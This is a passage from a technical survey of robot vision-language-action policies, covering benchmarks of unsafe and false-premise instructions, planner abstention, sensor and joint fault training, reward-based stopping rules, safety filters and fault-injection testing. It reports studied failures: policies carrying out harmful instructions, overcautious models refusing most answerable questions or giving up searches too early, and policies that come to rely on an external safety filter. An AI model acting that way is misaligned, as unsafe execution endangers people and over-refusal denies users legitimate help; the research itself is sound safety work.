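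Ranking policies by success rate alone could also put them in the wrong order. On the unsafe outlet task, the policy NORA succeeded slightly less often than another, VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but committed more often (62% against 46%).

A real Franka arm showed the same pattern in five groups of tasks, with 100 trials for each instruction. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In a task that involved handing something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89% of the safe trials and 82% of the unsafe ones. Like most imitation data, the demonstrations contained no deliberate stops.

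### What policies do when the premise is false

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested what policies physically do when an instruction can't be right. It rewrote the instructions for 40 LIBERO tasks to create 1,413 conflicts, leaving the scenes unchanged. Some instructions contradicted themselves, and others named absent objects, assumed false spatial relations or asked for something physically impossible. The benchmark ran eight VLAs on every task from five starting states and compared each run with the same model's run on the original instruction.

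The models succeeded in 78.7% to 99.0% of runs with the original instructions, and still completed the original task in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of runs with the conflicting instructions. For example, if the instruction names a rubber duck but the scene contains only the can of soup that the arm moved in training, completing the original task means moving the soup, which the instruction didn't ask for.

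Self-contradictory instructions reduced task completion the least. On average, the models completed the original task in 69.9% of those runs, compared with 64.3% for absent objects, about 51% for false spatial relations and about 47% for infeasible requests. π0.5 completed 93.8% of tasks with self-contradictory instructions and 95.0% with valid ones. Lower completion for the other conflicts doesn't prove that the policies detected a problem, because unfamiliar wording could also have caused the drops.

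Hou and colleagues looked more closely at runs in which a model had succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the conflicting one. They use the term "failed persistence" for cases where the arm still pursues the original goal but doesn't reach it. Three measurements compare each failed run with its successful twin:

- The arm covered, on average, 59% to 74% of its usual approach towards the original target, depending on the model.
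- The size of its movement commands fell by only 13% to 37%.
- Its path over the first 20 actions had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.85, where 1 means identical.

The similarity score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a motionless arm can score well above zero. The score equals exp(−d / 0.10), where d is the average distance in metres between matched points on the two paths. If the hand normally moves 10 centimetres in a straight line during those 20 actions, a motionless arm is 5 centimetres away on average and scores about 0.61. The approach and command measurements are more convincing, because a motionless arm would show 0% approach and a 100% reduction in command size. The failed runs varied widely, so some may have involved real disengagement.

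One likely cause is that in many training scenes, a policy can infer the task without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of episodes across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. If the image predicts the demonstrated motion, training does little to teach the policy to use the instruction, let alone to check it.

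Hou and colleagues tested a written warning that asked the policy to check an instruction's premises and not act if they conflicted. With π0-FAST, the warning cut completion of the original task under a conflict by 20.8 percentage points, but it also cut success on valid instructions by 38.8 points. With OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The warning evidently disrupted these policies more than it helped them reject conflicting instructions.

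### Planners that can answer in words

An end-to-end VLA that outputs only motion can't output a question such as "which mug?". Holding still is the closest it can get to a refusal, and a user can't tell that from a crash. Some robots instead have a planner, a vision-language model that takes the instruction and an image of the scene and outputs a plan for other software to carry out. A planner can output a question or a refusal in place of the plan.

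Yeke and colleagues tested whether planners refuse or question unsuitable instructions. They generated 6,069 such instructions for 1,250 images from five robotics datasets, and counted a response as abstention if the model refused, asked for clarification or otherwise withheld the requested action. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, at 39.0%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%.

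The six main models abstained on an average of 41.3% of instructions when the requested object was missing, but only 2.6% when several objects matched the description. GPT-5.4 most often failed by choosing one plausible target without asking. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no extra reasoning but only 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting, perhaps because longer reasoning gave it more chances to invent a workaround.

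The default prompt partly explains these low rates. It told the models to respond with what they would do to complete the task, and it never mentioned refusing or asking. Yeke and colleagues then tried three other prompts on a subset of 1,000 instructions:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Rules for when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
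| Rules and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

These are large improvements from a few paragraphs of text. But the rules and examples cover the same categories as the test, so the results don't show how a planner would handle a new kind of unsuitable instruction. The test also contains no valid instructions, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The table therefore can't show how many ordinary requests the new prompts would block.

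The results don't carry over to VLAs, even though both kinds of model receive images and text. The planners only described what they would do, and no robot moved. When Hou and colleagues gave VLAs a similar warning, it had inconsistent effects on their motion.

### When a robot refuses too much

A robot that constantly asks questions or refuses ordinary requests is safe but not very useful. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, measured this overcaution by testing models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions about indoor scenes. The models answered questions rather than moving objects, but the results show how a prompt that encourages abstention can affect them.

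Without such a prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 28.6% of the unanswerable questions, and 76.9% of its abstentions were justified. With the prompt, it abstained on 75.9%, but only 56.8% of its abstentions were justified. These figures imply that the share of answerable questions it refused rose from about 9% to 58%. In another test, a system that explored simulated homes received a more detailed prompt and abstained on 99.5% of unanswerable questions. Its overall accuracy of 49.7% implies that it also refused every answerable question.

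A robot can also give up on a search too soon. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look for objects in simulated homes. Half the instructions name an object that isn't in the specified room. Standard navigation agents have no way to report this, so the researchers added a NOT-FOUND action. They warn that agents trained by imitation may choose it prematurely, because many routes count as a reasonable search and the demonstrations don't mark when a search is complete.

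One such agent, DUET, reached the right room in 53.8% of episodes, and in 33.8% of all episodes it also correctly decided whether the object was there. When it reached the room, its decision was therefore right about 63% of the time, not far above the roughly 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. The researchers' own system, ROAM, saw 82.1% of the objects in the room, compared with 69.5% for DUET. Its decisions were still right only about 64% of the time, so searching more of the room evidently isn't enough if the robot can't reliably recognise what it sees.

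Su and colleagues also examined cases in which ROAM reported NOT-FOUND although the object was there. In 55.7% of them, it had not reached the right room. Uncertain perception accounted for 31.0% and poor exploration for 13.3%. A rule that forbids reporting NOT-FOUND before the robot reaches the right room could prevent many of these errors, if the robot can correctly identify the room it is in.

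The main score gives less credit for reports made without enough searching. It multiplies the credit for a correct decision by the share of the room's objects the agent has seen and by a measure of how efficiently it searched. An agent that correctly reports NOT-FOUND after seeing half the objects earns at most half the credit. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be to look behind the teapot and in the cupboard before reporting that there is no blue mug.

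### Checking with a separate model

A separate vision-language model can check instructions for any policy without retraining it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-32B, which received the instruction and the camera image at the start of a task and again about every 20 steps. If the model classified the task as unsafe, the software replaced the policy's actions with a hold before the commit stage.

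| Hazard | Unsafe tasks the judge caught | Safe tasks it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed every property hazard, a category that includes throwing away valuables. Putting a ring in a bin looks physically harmless, so perhaps the judge didn't classify it as dangerous. The judge needed both the instruction and the image to work well. With both, it caught 83% of unsafe tasks and flagged 14% of safe ones. With only the instruction, it caught 92% of unsafe tasks but flagged 25% of safe ones. With only the image, it caught 24% of unsafe tasks.

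As with failure detectors, most alarms will be false if real problems are rare. If 20 of 1,000 instructions are harmful, the judge with both inputs would stop about 17 of them and block about 135 harmless requests. Asking the user to confirm would make these false alarms less disruptive, but it wouldn't protect against a user who wants to cause harm. The robot could ask for confirmation when the possible damage is small and refuse when someone might get hurt.

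### Training the policy to refuse or verify

The other option is to add refusals to the training data. For each harmful instruction, Chen and colleagues' software generates a demonstration in which the arm starts the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to a safe home position before the commit stage. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations.

In simulation, the share of unsafe runs in which π0 reached the commit stage fell from 61% to 6%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. On the real arm, completion of unsafe tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and average success on safe tasks was nearly unchanged at 47.4%. For the task of discarding valuables, safe success dropped from 42% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

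These policies may have learned to refuse certain words and objects without learning to recognise danger. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved safe and unsafe tasks that were hard to tell apart, such as handing something to a baby. Wu and colleagues found direct evidence of a similar shortcut in question answering. After they trained their model on examples of abstention, it caught 83.3% of unanswerable questions whether it received the right images or random ones, so it was relying on the wording of the questions.

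The twins in *HazardArena* can't fully rule out this shortcut, because their instructions also use different words. A stricter test would change only the scene and keep the same instruction. For "give the child the mug", the mug could be empty in one scene and full of steaming tea in the other. A policy that refuses in both scenes or in neither hasn't learned to judge the danger.

A trained refusal also leaves the user without an explanation. An arm that reaches towards a socket and then returns home looks faulty, and the user may repeat the instruction. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLA to reply in words as well as act. In its method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, the model first checks whether the instruction refers to absent objects or conditions. If so, the model explains the problem or asks for clarification, and can suggest an alternative that fits the scene.

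The training data pair valid instructions with false-premise ones, so the model is trained on when to proceed as well as when to object. Hsieh and colleagues report that this improved detection of false premises by 58.89% over baselines and increased successful responses to them by 27.89%. They don't specify in their summary whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and neither figure measures how often the model wrongly questions a valid instruction.

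Building the check into the policy avoids running a second large model, but the check and the motion then depend on the same perception. If the robot is told to pick up a blue mug and the model mistakes a green one for it, the model will approve the instruction and pick up the wrong mug. A separate planner with its own image encoder may catch that error, but if it checks only at the start, it will miss a child who reaches for the mug halfway through the task. A robot that works around people needs repeated checks and a policy or controller that can stop safely when a check fails.

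## Training the response in simulation

A policy trained only on clean demonstrations has no examples of what to do when a camera goes black or a joint locks. A simulator can produce many such examples without endangering anyone. The developer still has to decide which faults the policy should keep working despite and which should end the task.

Continuing after a fault makes sense when the remaining sensors and joints are enough for the task, or when stopping is more dangerous. An arm that loses its scene camera while lowering a mug may still finish using the wrist camera. If it loses both cameras, it should hold still because it cannot see whether a hand has moved under the mug. A walking robot that loses one leg sensor may need to keep moving, because it could fall if it stops.

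### Sensor masking

Sensor masking hides some of a policy's inputs during training so that it learns to act on the rest. Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, first presented in 2024, tested it on policies that learn by reinforcement, which means trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Their motivating example is Cassie, a two-legged robot that toppled when they cut its power during a squat. The method works as follows:

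1. The developer lists the sensors that may fail, such as the angle sensors in the legs or the individual cameras.
2. For each batch of training data, the software picks a random group of sensors, always leaving out at least one. It then drops each sensor in the group with probability p.
3. Each joint sensor has a mask bit, which is 1 if the reading is present and 0 if it is missing. The policy receives these bits along with the readings.
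4. A separate network turns each camera image into a list of 512 numbers, and a transformer combines the lists. If a camera is missing, the software leaves its list out.
5. The reward stays the same, so the policy has to find a way to do the task with whatever inputs remain.
6. On the robot, a fault detector sets the mask bits and removes the failed cameras.

If all group sizes are equally likely, a group contains half the sensors on average, so each sensor is missing from p/2 of the batches. The mask bits let the policy distinguish a dead sensor that reports zero from a joint that is at zero.

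Skand and colleagues compared masking with two ways of replacing a missing sensor reading. Replacing it with zero worked when the policy hardly used that sensor, but on Walker, a simulated two-legged figure, the worst sensor failure gave a score 5 to 20 times lower than the mildest. The other method used a network to predict the missing reading from the previous ten states. On a simulated Cassie, its predictions were accurate for 5 to 10 steps and much worse after 15 to 20. The robot then struggled to balance and fell after about 250 steps. A wrong prediction causes an unusual movement, which puts the robot in a state where the next prediction is worse. The masked policies kept high scores on both robots.

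Masking also worked for cameras. In five simulated manipulation tasks, the robot had colour and depth images from two viewpoints. An ordinary policy with all four inputs succeeded in 87% of episodes on average. With one input missing, policies trained with masking succeeded in 81%, while policies with the same network but trained without masking succeeded in 19%, so the benefit comes mainly from the training rather than from the network's ability to accept missing inputs.

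On the real Cassie, the ordinary policy fell whenever a shin sensor was missing. The masked policy walked in every test, even without any of the four leg sensors. Without all four, it walked about 27% faster than the commanded 0.25 metres per second, covering the 2.43-metre course in 7.65 seconds instead of 9.72. The extra speed could matter near people. Each condition had only two trials.

Masking doesn't detect faults. The experiments assumed that the robot already knew which sensors had failed, and they masked only sensors that the low-level controller didn't need. Masking would not protect against a frozen camera whose fault went undetected, because the policy would still receive its images.

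### Training with black images

Suh and colleagues tried a simpler version without mask bits on π0.5. They replaced one camera's image with a black one in 20% of training samples and left the demonstrated action unchanged, so the policy had to recognise the fault from the image. The table shows the percentage of simulated episodes that policies with proprioception completed when the fault was present from the start.

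| Images blacked out in training | Normal | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene, 20% | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist, 20% | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either camera, 10% each | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

Training with the scene camera's image blacked out almost eliminated the effect of that fault, without reducing performance on normal images. It also raised success when the scene camera's image froze from 2.7% to 53.0%, although the training data contained no frozen images. The 53.0% is the average of two training runs that scored 45.3% and 60.7%, so a single run gives only a rough idea of the benefit.

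The protection against freezing mostly disappeared when training blacked out either camera. A lower rate of scene blackouts doesn't fully explain this, since policies trained with only the scene camera blacked out, in 10% of samples, still succeeded 34.3% of the time under scene freezing, compared with 12.7% when the wrist camera was also blacked out in 10%. A likely reason is that a policy trained only with scene blackouts can learn to rely on the wrist camera all the time, so a frozen scene image misleads it less, whereas a policy that may lose either camera has to keep using both. GR00T showed the same pattern, with 58.0% success under scene freezing after training with scene blackouts only and 7.3% after training with blackouts of either camera. A developer who doesn't know which camera will fail, and so trains with blackouts of both, therefore gets good protection against blackout but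 little against freezing.

Training with old images did little to help a policy cope with a frozen camera. Suh and colleagues continued training the released π0.5 model with some images from the start of the grasp or from 8 to 40 frames earlier. The success rate rose from zero to 7.3% when the scene camera froze and stayed at zero when the wrist camera froze.

Blackout training had mixed physical effects. When the scene camera froze, scene training with proprioception reduced the share of episodes in which the arm disturbed other objects from 25.3% to 6.0%. When the wrist camera froze, wrist training without proprioception increased the share of time steps in which the arm touched objects other than its target from 5.91% to 9.98%, and the arm completed none of the episodes. Excessive joint speeds fell from 2.93% to 0.39% of steps in the same test, so a developer who measured only joint speed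 would have recorded an improvement.

Training a policy to tolerate a fault can also remove an accidental safeguard. Before training, π0.5 without proprioception completed no episodes with a black wrist camera, but it touched other objects in only 0.4% of steps, compared with 2.3% with normal images. After wrist training, it completed 56.0% of episodes and touched other objects in 3.5% of steps. Black images tend to make an untrained policy send smaller movement commands, so it often fails without moving far. At best, this unplanned behaviour resembles a hold. Training teaches the policy to move again, including in the 44% of episodes in which it still fails. A developer who trains for tolerance should therefore add an explicit stop for the cases the policy can't handle.

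### Replacing a faulty camera's data

Retraining a large policy is expensive, so Suh and colleagues also tested a repair that leaves the policy unchanged. A VLA first converts each image into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent small areas of the image. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 2,550 normal training images, separately for each camera and each position in the image:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

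When a camera's image was black or repeated, the software replaced the image's embeddings with these averages. The policy then received data that resembled a typical image but contained no information about the current scene. The table gives π0.5's success rate with proprioception, before and after this repair.

| Fault | From the start | At the grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 22.7% → 64.7% | 60.7% → 76.7% |
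| Scene camera frozen | 6.0% → 68.0% | 7.3% → 76.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 23.3% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 50.7% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% → 26.0% | 68.7% → 47.3% |

The repair helped whenever the scene camera failed at these two points. It hurt performance when the wrist camera failed at the grasp, possibly because the average mixes images of open and closed grippers and gives the policy a misleading picture of a hand that is already holding something. The software should therefore choose the repair according to the camera and the stage of the task. Each repair also needs testing on each policy, because this one reduced GR00T's success when the scene camera was black.

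With a frozen camera, the average replaces a misleading picture. When the fault was present from the start, the share of episodes in which π0.5 disturbed other objects fell by 15.3 percentage points for the scene camera and 16.0 for the wrist camera. With a black scene camera, that share rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy treats the average as a valid image and moves more freely, although it has no current view from that camera. Over 150 episodes, the repair added 63 successes and 10 episodes with a disturbed object. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm disturbing an object could cause, which is greater for a cup of hot tea than for a plastic block.

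### Joints that lock or stiffen

Sometimes the cameras and the policy work but the robot's body doesn't carry out the command. A joint can lock, lose part of its range or become stiff. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated all three faults in LIBERO on a seven-joint Franka arm.

In one test, a joint was locked for a set number of steps and then released, so the policy finished the episode with a healthy arm. The longer the lock lasted, the less often the policy succeeded. While the joint is stuck, the hand drifts away from the path the policy learned, and the policy may not be able to bring it back. Clearing the fault is therefore not always enough for the robot to continue safely. After a long fault, the robot may have to return to a known position and start again.

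Jo and colleagues then built J-PARC, a small add-on that corrects the policy's commands while the fault lasts:

1. In simulation, the software runs the policy twice from the same starting state, once with a healthy arm and once with a locked joint.
2. At each step, it measures the distance between the hand in the faulty run and the next hand position in the healthy run. If the distance is 2 centimetres or less, the correction is zero.
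3. If the distance is greater, the software computes a new movement command a* that points from the hand's position x to the next healthy position x_ref:

   a* = (‖a‖ / d) · (x_ref − x)

   where a is the policy's own command and d is the distance the hand moved in that step of the healthy run. The correction is a* − a.
4. One small network learns to recognise which joint is faulty from the joints' recent movements.
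5. A second network learns to predict the correction from the arm's state, the recent commands and the first network's output.
6. On the robot, J-PARC adds the correction to the three numbers that move the hand. It leaves the rotation, the gripper and the policy itself unchanged.

| Locked joint | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the base) | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
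| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 (nearest the hand) | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Average | 48.4% | 55.2% |

The right response depends on which joint has failed. With joint 5 locked, the policy can usually continue, but with joint 1 or 3 locked it should stop, because no correction helped in those cases. The first network already identifies the failed joint, so its output could be used to make that decision.

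J-PARC was trained only on locked joints, but it also helped with stiff ones. At the highest friction setting, it raised average success from 55.1% to 59.2%. With a joint locked, a conventional method that recalculates the arm's pose around that joint had 46.8% success, slightly worse than no correction, even though it was given the locked joint's identity. It corrects each step separately, so small errors can add up.

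On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 failed every trial with joint 4 or 5 locked, while J-PARC succeeded in most. The test covered only these joints because locking the others made the task nearly impossible or risked damaging the arm. Joints 4 and 5 were the mildest cases in simulation, but the simulated arm is built differently, so its joint numbers don't correspond exactly to the WidowX's.

J-PARC could be dangerous if a joint has stopped because it is pressing against someone. Suppose the hand should have moved 1 centimetre but is now 3 centimetres from the next healthy position. The formula gives a command three times as large as the policy's own, up to the maximum the software allows. The larger command helps a worn joint but pushes harder against a trapped arm. Jo and colleagues measured task success, not contact force, so a robot that uses this correction near people needs a separate force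 limit.

### Recovery data

Clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from one. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan et al., 2025) generated recovery data automatically in ManiSkill, a simulator for robot manipulation. Its motion planner completes a task by moving the arm through a series of poses, here called A, B, C and D.

The software either shifts or rotates one pose, so the arm goes to B′ instead of B, or makes the arm stand still for a while. If the task then fails, the software picks a point on the faulty path and a point on the correct path. The difference between them is a candidate recovery action, expressed as the same seven numbers a VLA outputs. The software then replays the task with that action included and keeps the example only if the arm succeeds, which removes corrections that would knock over the object on the way back.

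This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and recovery actions for three tasks with cubes. Lin and colleagues used these pairs and about 56,000 examples without failures to train a vision-language model that assists a VLA. Every ten steps, the assistant checks recent images and, if it predicts a failure, moves the arm before returning control to the VLA.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with the assistant |
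|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% |

Each figure covers 75 simulated runs. π0-FAST's gain of three runs could easily be chance, while OpenVLA's gain of 17 is more convincing. Some of the successful corrections were small nudges to a stuck arm.

In a separate test, the trained assistant correctly classified 90.9% of examples as failures or successes, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o. A model that always answered "no failure" scored 24%, so always answering "failure" would have scored about 76%, which is higher than GPT-4o but lower than the assistant.

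The data cover errors in the arm's motion, but not errors such as handling the wrong object. They also contain no failures that should end the task, because the software discards every example without a working recovery. An assistant trained this way learns to respond to every problem with a correction. The discarded examples could help teach it to stop, since a state from which none of many candidate actions rescues the arm is a good place to demonstrate stopping. For harmful instructions, Chen and colleagues similarly added demonstrations in which the arm turns back before it does any damage.

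### How the reward sets the stopping point

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to label each state as "continue" or "stop". The reward determines where a well-trained policy will stop. Suppose a success earns 1 point, harm costs H points and a safe stop costs c. If the policy has a probability p of succeeding, and every unsuccessful run causes harm, continuing earns on average

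p − (1 − p)·H

while stopping earns −c. Stopping is better when p − (1 − p)·H < −c, which rearranges to

p < (H − c) / (1 + H)

| Cost of harm H | Stop if the chance of success is below (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the penalty for harm, H, is no larger than the penalty for stopping, the policy should never stop. This includes the common case where the reward counts only successes, so H is zero. At H = 100, the policy should stop even when its cameras work properly, because π0.5 succeeds in only about 95% of normal episodes.

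That last result assumes that every unsuccessful run causes harm, but many failed runs end with the arm hovering over an empty table. If q is the probability that a run causes harm, whether or not the task succeeds, the policy should stop when q·H > p + c. With a black scene camera and replaced embeddings, π0.5 succeeded in 64.7% of episodes and disturbed another object in 13.3%. If each disturbance counts as harm and c = 0.2, stopping is better when H is above about 6.4. The rule that counts every failure as harm would have stopped the robot at any H above 2.4. Developers should therefore measure harm separately in simulation rather than infer it from failure.

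The penalty for stopping, c, also depends on the robot's state. It is low for an arm with an empty gripper and higher for one that is pouring tea. Cassie falls if it stops mid-stride, so c is about as large as H. The threshold is then close to zero, and the robot should keep walking even if its chance of success is poor.

Training can go wrong if stopping is penalized too lightly at the beginning. A new policy may succeed in only 5% of runs, below the 40% threshold for H = 1, so it can learn to stop immediately and never get enough practice to improve. Su and colleagues raised a similar concern about search agents that report too soon that an object is missing. One remedy is to train the policy on the task first and introduce the stop action later.

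When a policy can't detect a fault, the share of faulty runs in training can affect whether it learns to start or stop. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of healthy runs and in none with a frozen camera, and it receives no timestamps. At the start of a run, both cases look the same. If 20% of training runs have a frozen camera, the chance of success is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. With H = 10, the policy learns to stop at the start of every run. If the camera freezes in only one in 1,000 real runs, the chance of success is 94.9% and the policy should start. Adding a timestamp or a mask bit solves this by letting the policy learn different responses to healthy and faulty input.

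### Training with the safety filter on or off

The developer also has to decide whether the safety filter should already run during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes three options:

- The filter runs only on the finished robot. This is simple, but the policy may never learn to act safely by itself.
- The filter also runs during training. Exploration is safer, but the policy may come to rely on the filter.
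- The training also penalises the policy for the filter's corrections or for getting too close to a limit, so it learns to propose safe commands.

A VLA trained on demonstrations usually gets the first option by default, because no filter changes its commands during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier work in which policies that were unaware of a filter kept attempting unsafe actions. The arm that gets stuck in front of the teapot is an example.

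A policy trained with the safety filter on can learn to avoid being blocked. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected the steering of a simulated drifting car. It intervened heavily early in training and less often later, and the policy learned faster and earned higher rewards than without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one filter both in training and on the finished robot, so that the policy can learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

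*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* offers a proof that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can still reach the best performance that the safety constraint allows. This addresses the common objection that a filter limits what the policy can learn. Learned filters weaken such guarantees. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter alongside the policy, notes that its filter only approximates the ideal one, so its theoretical result does not guarantee the safety of the finished controller.

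A policy can learn to rely on the filter because of how training assigns credit. Suppose the policy commands 0.5 metres per second towards a wall, the filter reduces this to 0.2, and nothing bad happens. If the training data record the 0.5, the policy learns that 0.5 is safe at that distance, which is true only while the filter works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends training the critic, a network that estimates future reward, on the command the robot executed.

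Not every algorithm can learn from the filtered command. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, have to record the original command. They treat the filter as part of the robot's environment. According to the paper, the policy may then perform poorly without the filter, but this isn't a problem if the filter stays on.

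*CBF-RL* (2025) tested this reliance by removing the filter after training and running the policies in more than 1,000 random simulated environments. A policy trained with the filter alone did well while the filter was on and much worse without it. A policy that also received a reward for staying safe still reached its goal without the filter. In the wall example, such a reward could penalise the policy in proportion to the size of the correction, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres per second, so the policy would earn more reward by slowing down on its own.

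A policy that relies on the filter can be unsafe even with the filter on, because filters fail too. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe command in 100, and a cautious policy proposes an unsafe command in one run in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe command reaches the motors in about one run in 100,000. If a policy that relies on the same filter proposes an unsafe command in one run in ten, one reaches the motors in about one run in 1,000.

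A frozen position reading would be especially dangerous for such a policy, which depends on the filter to brake. As with sensor masking, developers can switch off the filter or freeze its position reading in some simulated training runs, and penalize collisions. The real robot should stop if it loses the filter, unless the policy has passed the same tests without it.

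## Testing the response by injecting faults in simulation

After training the policy and building its monitors, watchdogs and filters, the developer must test whether they work together. Most real faults are too rare to wait for, so the developer causes them deliberately, first in a simulator.

### Where a fault can enter

| Injection point | Fault in the mug example | Component under test |
|---|---|---|
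| Sensor message | The wrist camera repeats its last image | Input checks |
| Instruction | "Pour the tea over the keyboard" | Instruction check |
| Scene | A clear glass mug replaces the ceramic one | Confidence score |
| Policy process | A script kills the policy server in mid-carry | Watchdog timer |
| Action | A command swings the mug towards the shelf | Safety filter |
| Timing | Each answer arrives 0.4 seconds late | Expiry times |

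The fault has to enter before the component under test. If a script changes the motor command after the safety filter has run, the filter never receives the bad command, and the test checks only the low-level controller's limits.

Drone developers already have a vocabulary for such faults. PX4's *System Failure Injection*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source flight controller, defines these types among others:

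| Type | What the sensor does | Equivalent for a wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Stops publishing | No image arrives |
| Stuck | Reports the same value constantly | The image freezes |
| Garbage | Publishes random noise | The pixels are scrambled |
| Wrong | Publishes invalid values that look reasonable | The image comes from another robot's camera |
| Slow | Publishes at a reduced rate | Five images arrive per second instead of 30 |

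The other types are delayed, intermittent and drift. "Slow", "delayed" and "intermittent" are valid in the command, but PX4 doesn't list them among the faults that take effect in simulators or on real hardware. The software can also accept a command that the chosen simulator then ignores. Setting GPS data to "wrong" can change the reported signal quality but not the reported position, so a developer who expects the drone to drift off course will see it fly normally and may wrongly credit the safety software.

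Some of the details carry over well to robot arms. In the Gazebo simulator, the "stuck" fault makes the software keep sending a drone's last good visual position estimate with fresh timestamps, so a timestamp check misses the freeze. PX4 also separates motor failures that are reported to the control software from those that are not. Tests for an arm need both kinds of fault, because a camera driver that returns an error exercises different code from one that silently resends an old image.

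### What a test has to specify

Many robots run on ROS 2, a set of software tools that passes messages between a robot's programs. ros2-fault-injection's *Fault Configuration* describes a package that intercepts those messages. The package can drop messages with a set probability, delay them, add a constant error or noise, and make a service call fail. The developer writes a scenario file that gives each fault a name, a start time, a duration and settings. One example adds 1 metre to the robot's reported position and 15 degrees to its reported heading, starting after 5 seconds and lasting 10 seconds.

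It covers wheeled robots better than arms. Its joint fault changes reported speeds but not angles, and it has no camera fault, so a developer would have to write a joint-angle fault and a camera fault for the mug-carrying arm. The scenario can include automatic pass/fail assertions, but they check only whether a fault switched on or off by a deadline, so they can all pass even if the robot drives into a wall.

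A complete test also needs random seeds, an expected response and a safety oracle, a rule that decides from the recorded run whether the robot violated a safety requirement. For a frozen camera, the specification could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | The wrist camera repeats its last image with new timestamps |
| Onset | 0.3 seconds after the mug leaves the table |
| Duration | Until the end of the run |
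| Seeds | One for the scene, one for the policy's random draws |
| Expected response | The arm brakes, holds the mug and reports a camera fault |
| Safety oracle | The mug tilts less than 15 degrees and touches nothing, and the arm stays still after stopping |

The fault's onset is timed relative to an event in the task because a fixed clock time would fall in a different part of the task in each run. If the grasp happens at some point between 3 and 5 seconds into the run and takes a quarter of a second, a fault at exactly 4 seconds will usually miss it.

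The recording should continue well after the fault. In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications* (2025), Ma, Patel and colleagues injected errors into the joint angle readings of a simulated Franka arm that was drilling or welding near two motionless hands. Their oracle recorded a violation whenever the tool came within 20 centimetres of a hand. In the run they describe in detail, the arm accelerated some time after the fault began and then collided.

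A constant error in one joint produced 1,402 violating samples in the welding runs and 1,092 in the drilling runs. Random noise produced none, because the path planner usually couldn't find a path until the noise stopped, so the robot waited or skipped a step. Ma and colleagues ran 50 trials for each task and error type but counted samples, so the totals don't show how many trials became dangerous. The arm also used a conventional planner, whereas a learned policy has no planning step that can fail in this way and might keep moving despite the noise.

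### EAST: checking that the fault happened

Tian and colleagues built the most complete published version of this procedure for learned policies. Their framework, EAST, has eight fault operators, which they derived from 107 safety-related findings in 15 papers. They first ran each operator 200 times:

| Operator | Runs in which the policy met the hazard | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
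| Hide the target in the camera image | 150 | 85 |
| Remove the target from the instruction | 166 | 67 |
| Swap objects or arms in the instruction | 166 | 67 |
| Move or turn an object | 116 | 68 |
| Change an object's friction | 166 | 68 |
| Override the gripper command | 103 | 76 |
| Delay one arm's commands | 163 | 68 |
| Change the release timing in a handover | 200 | 200 |

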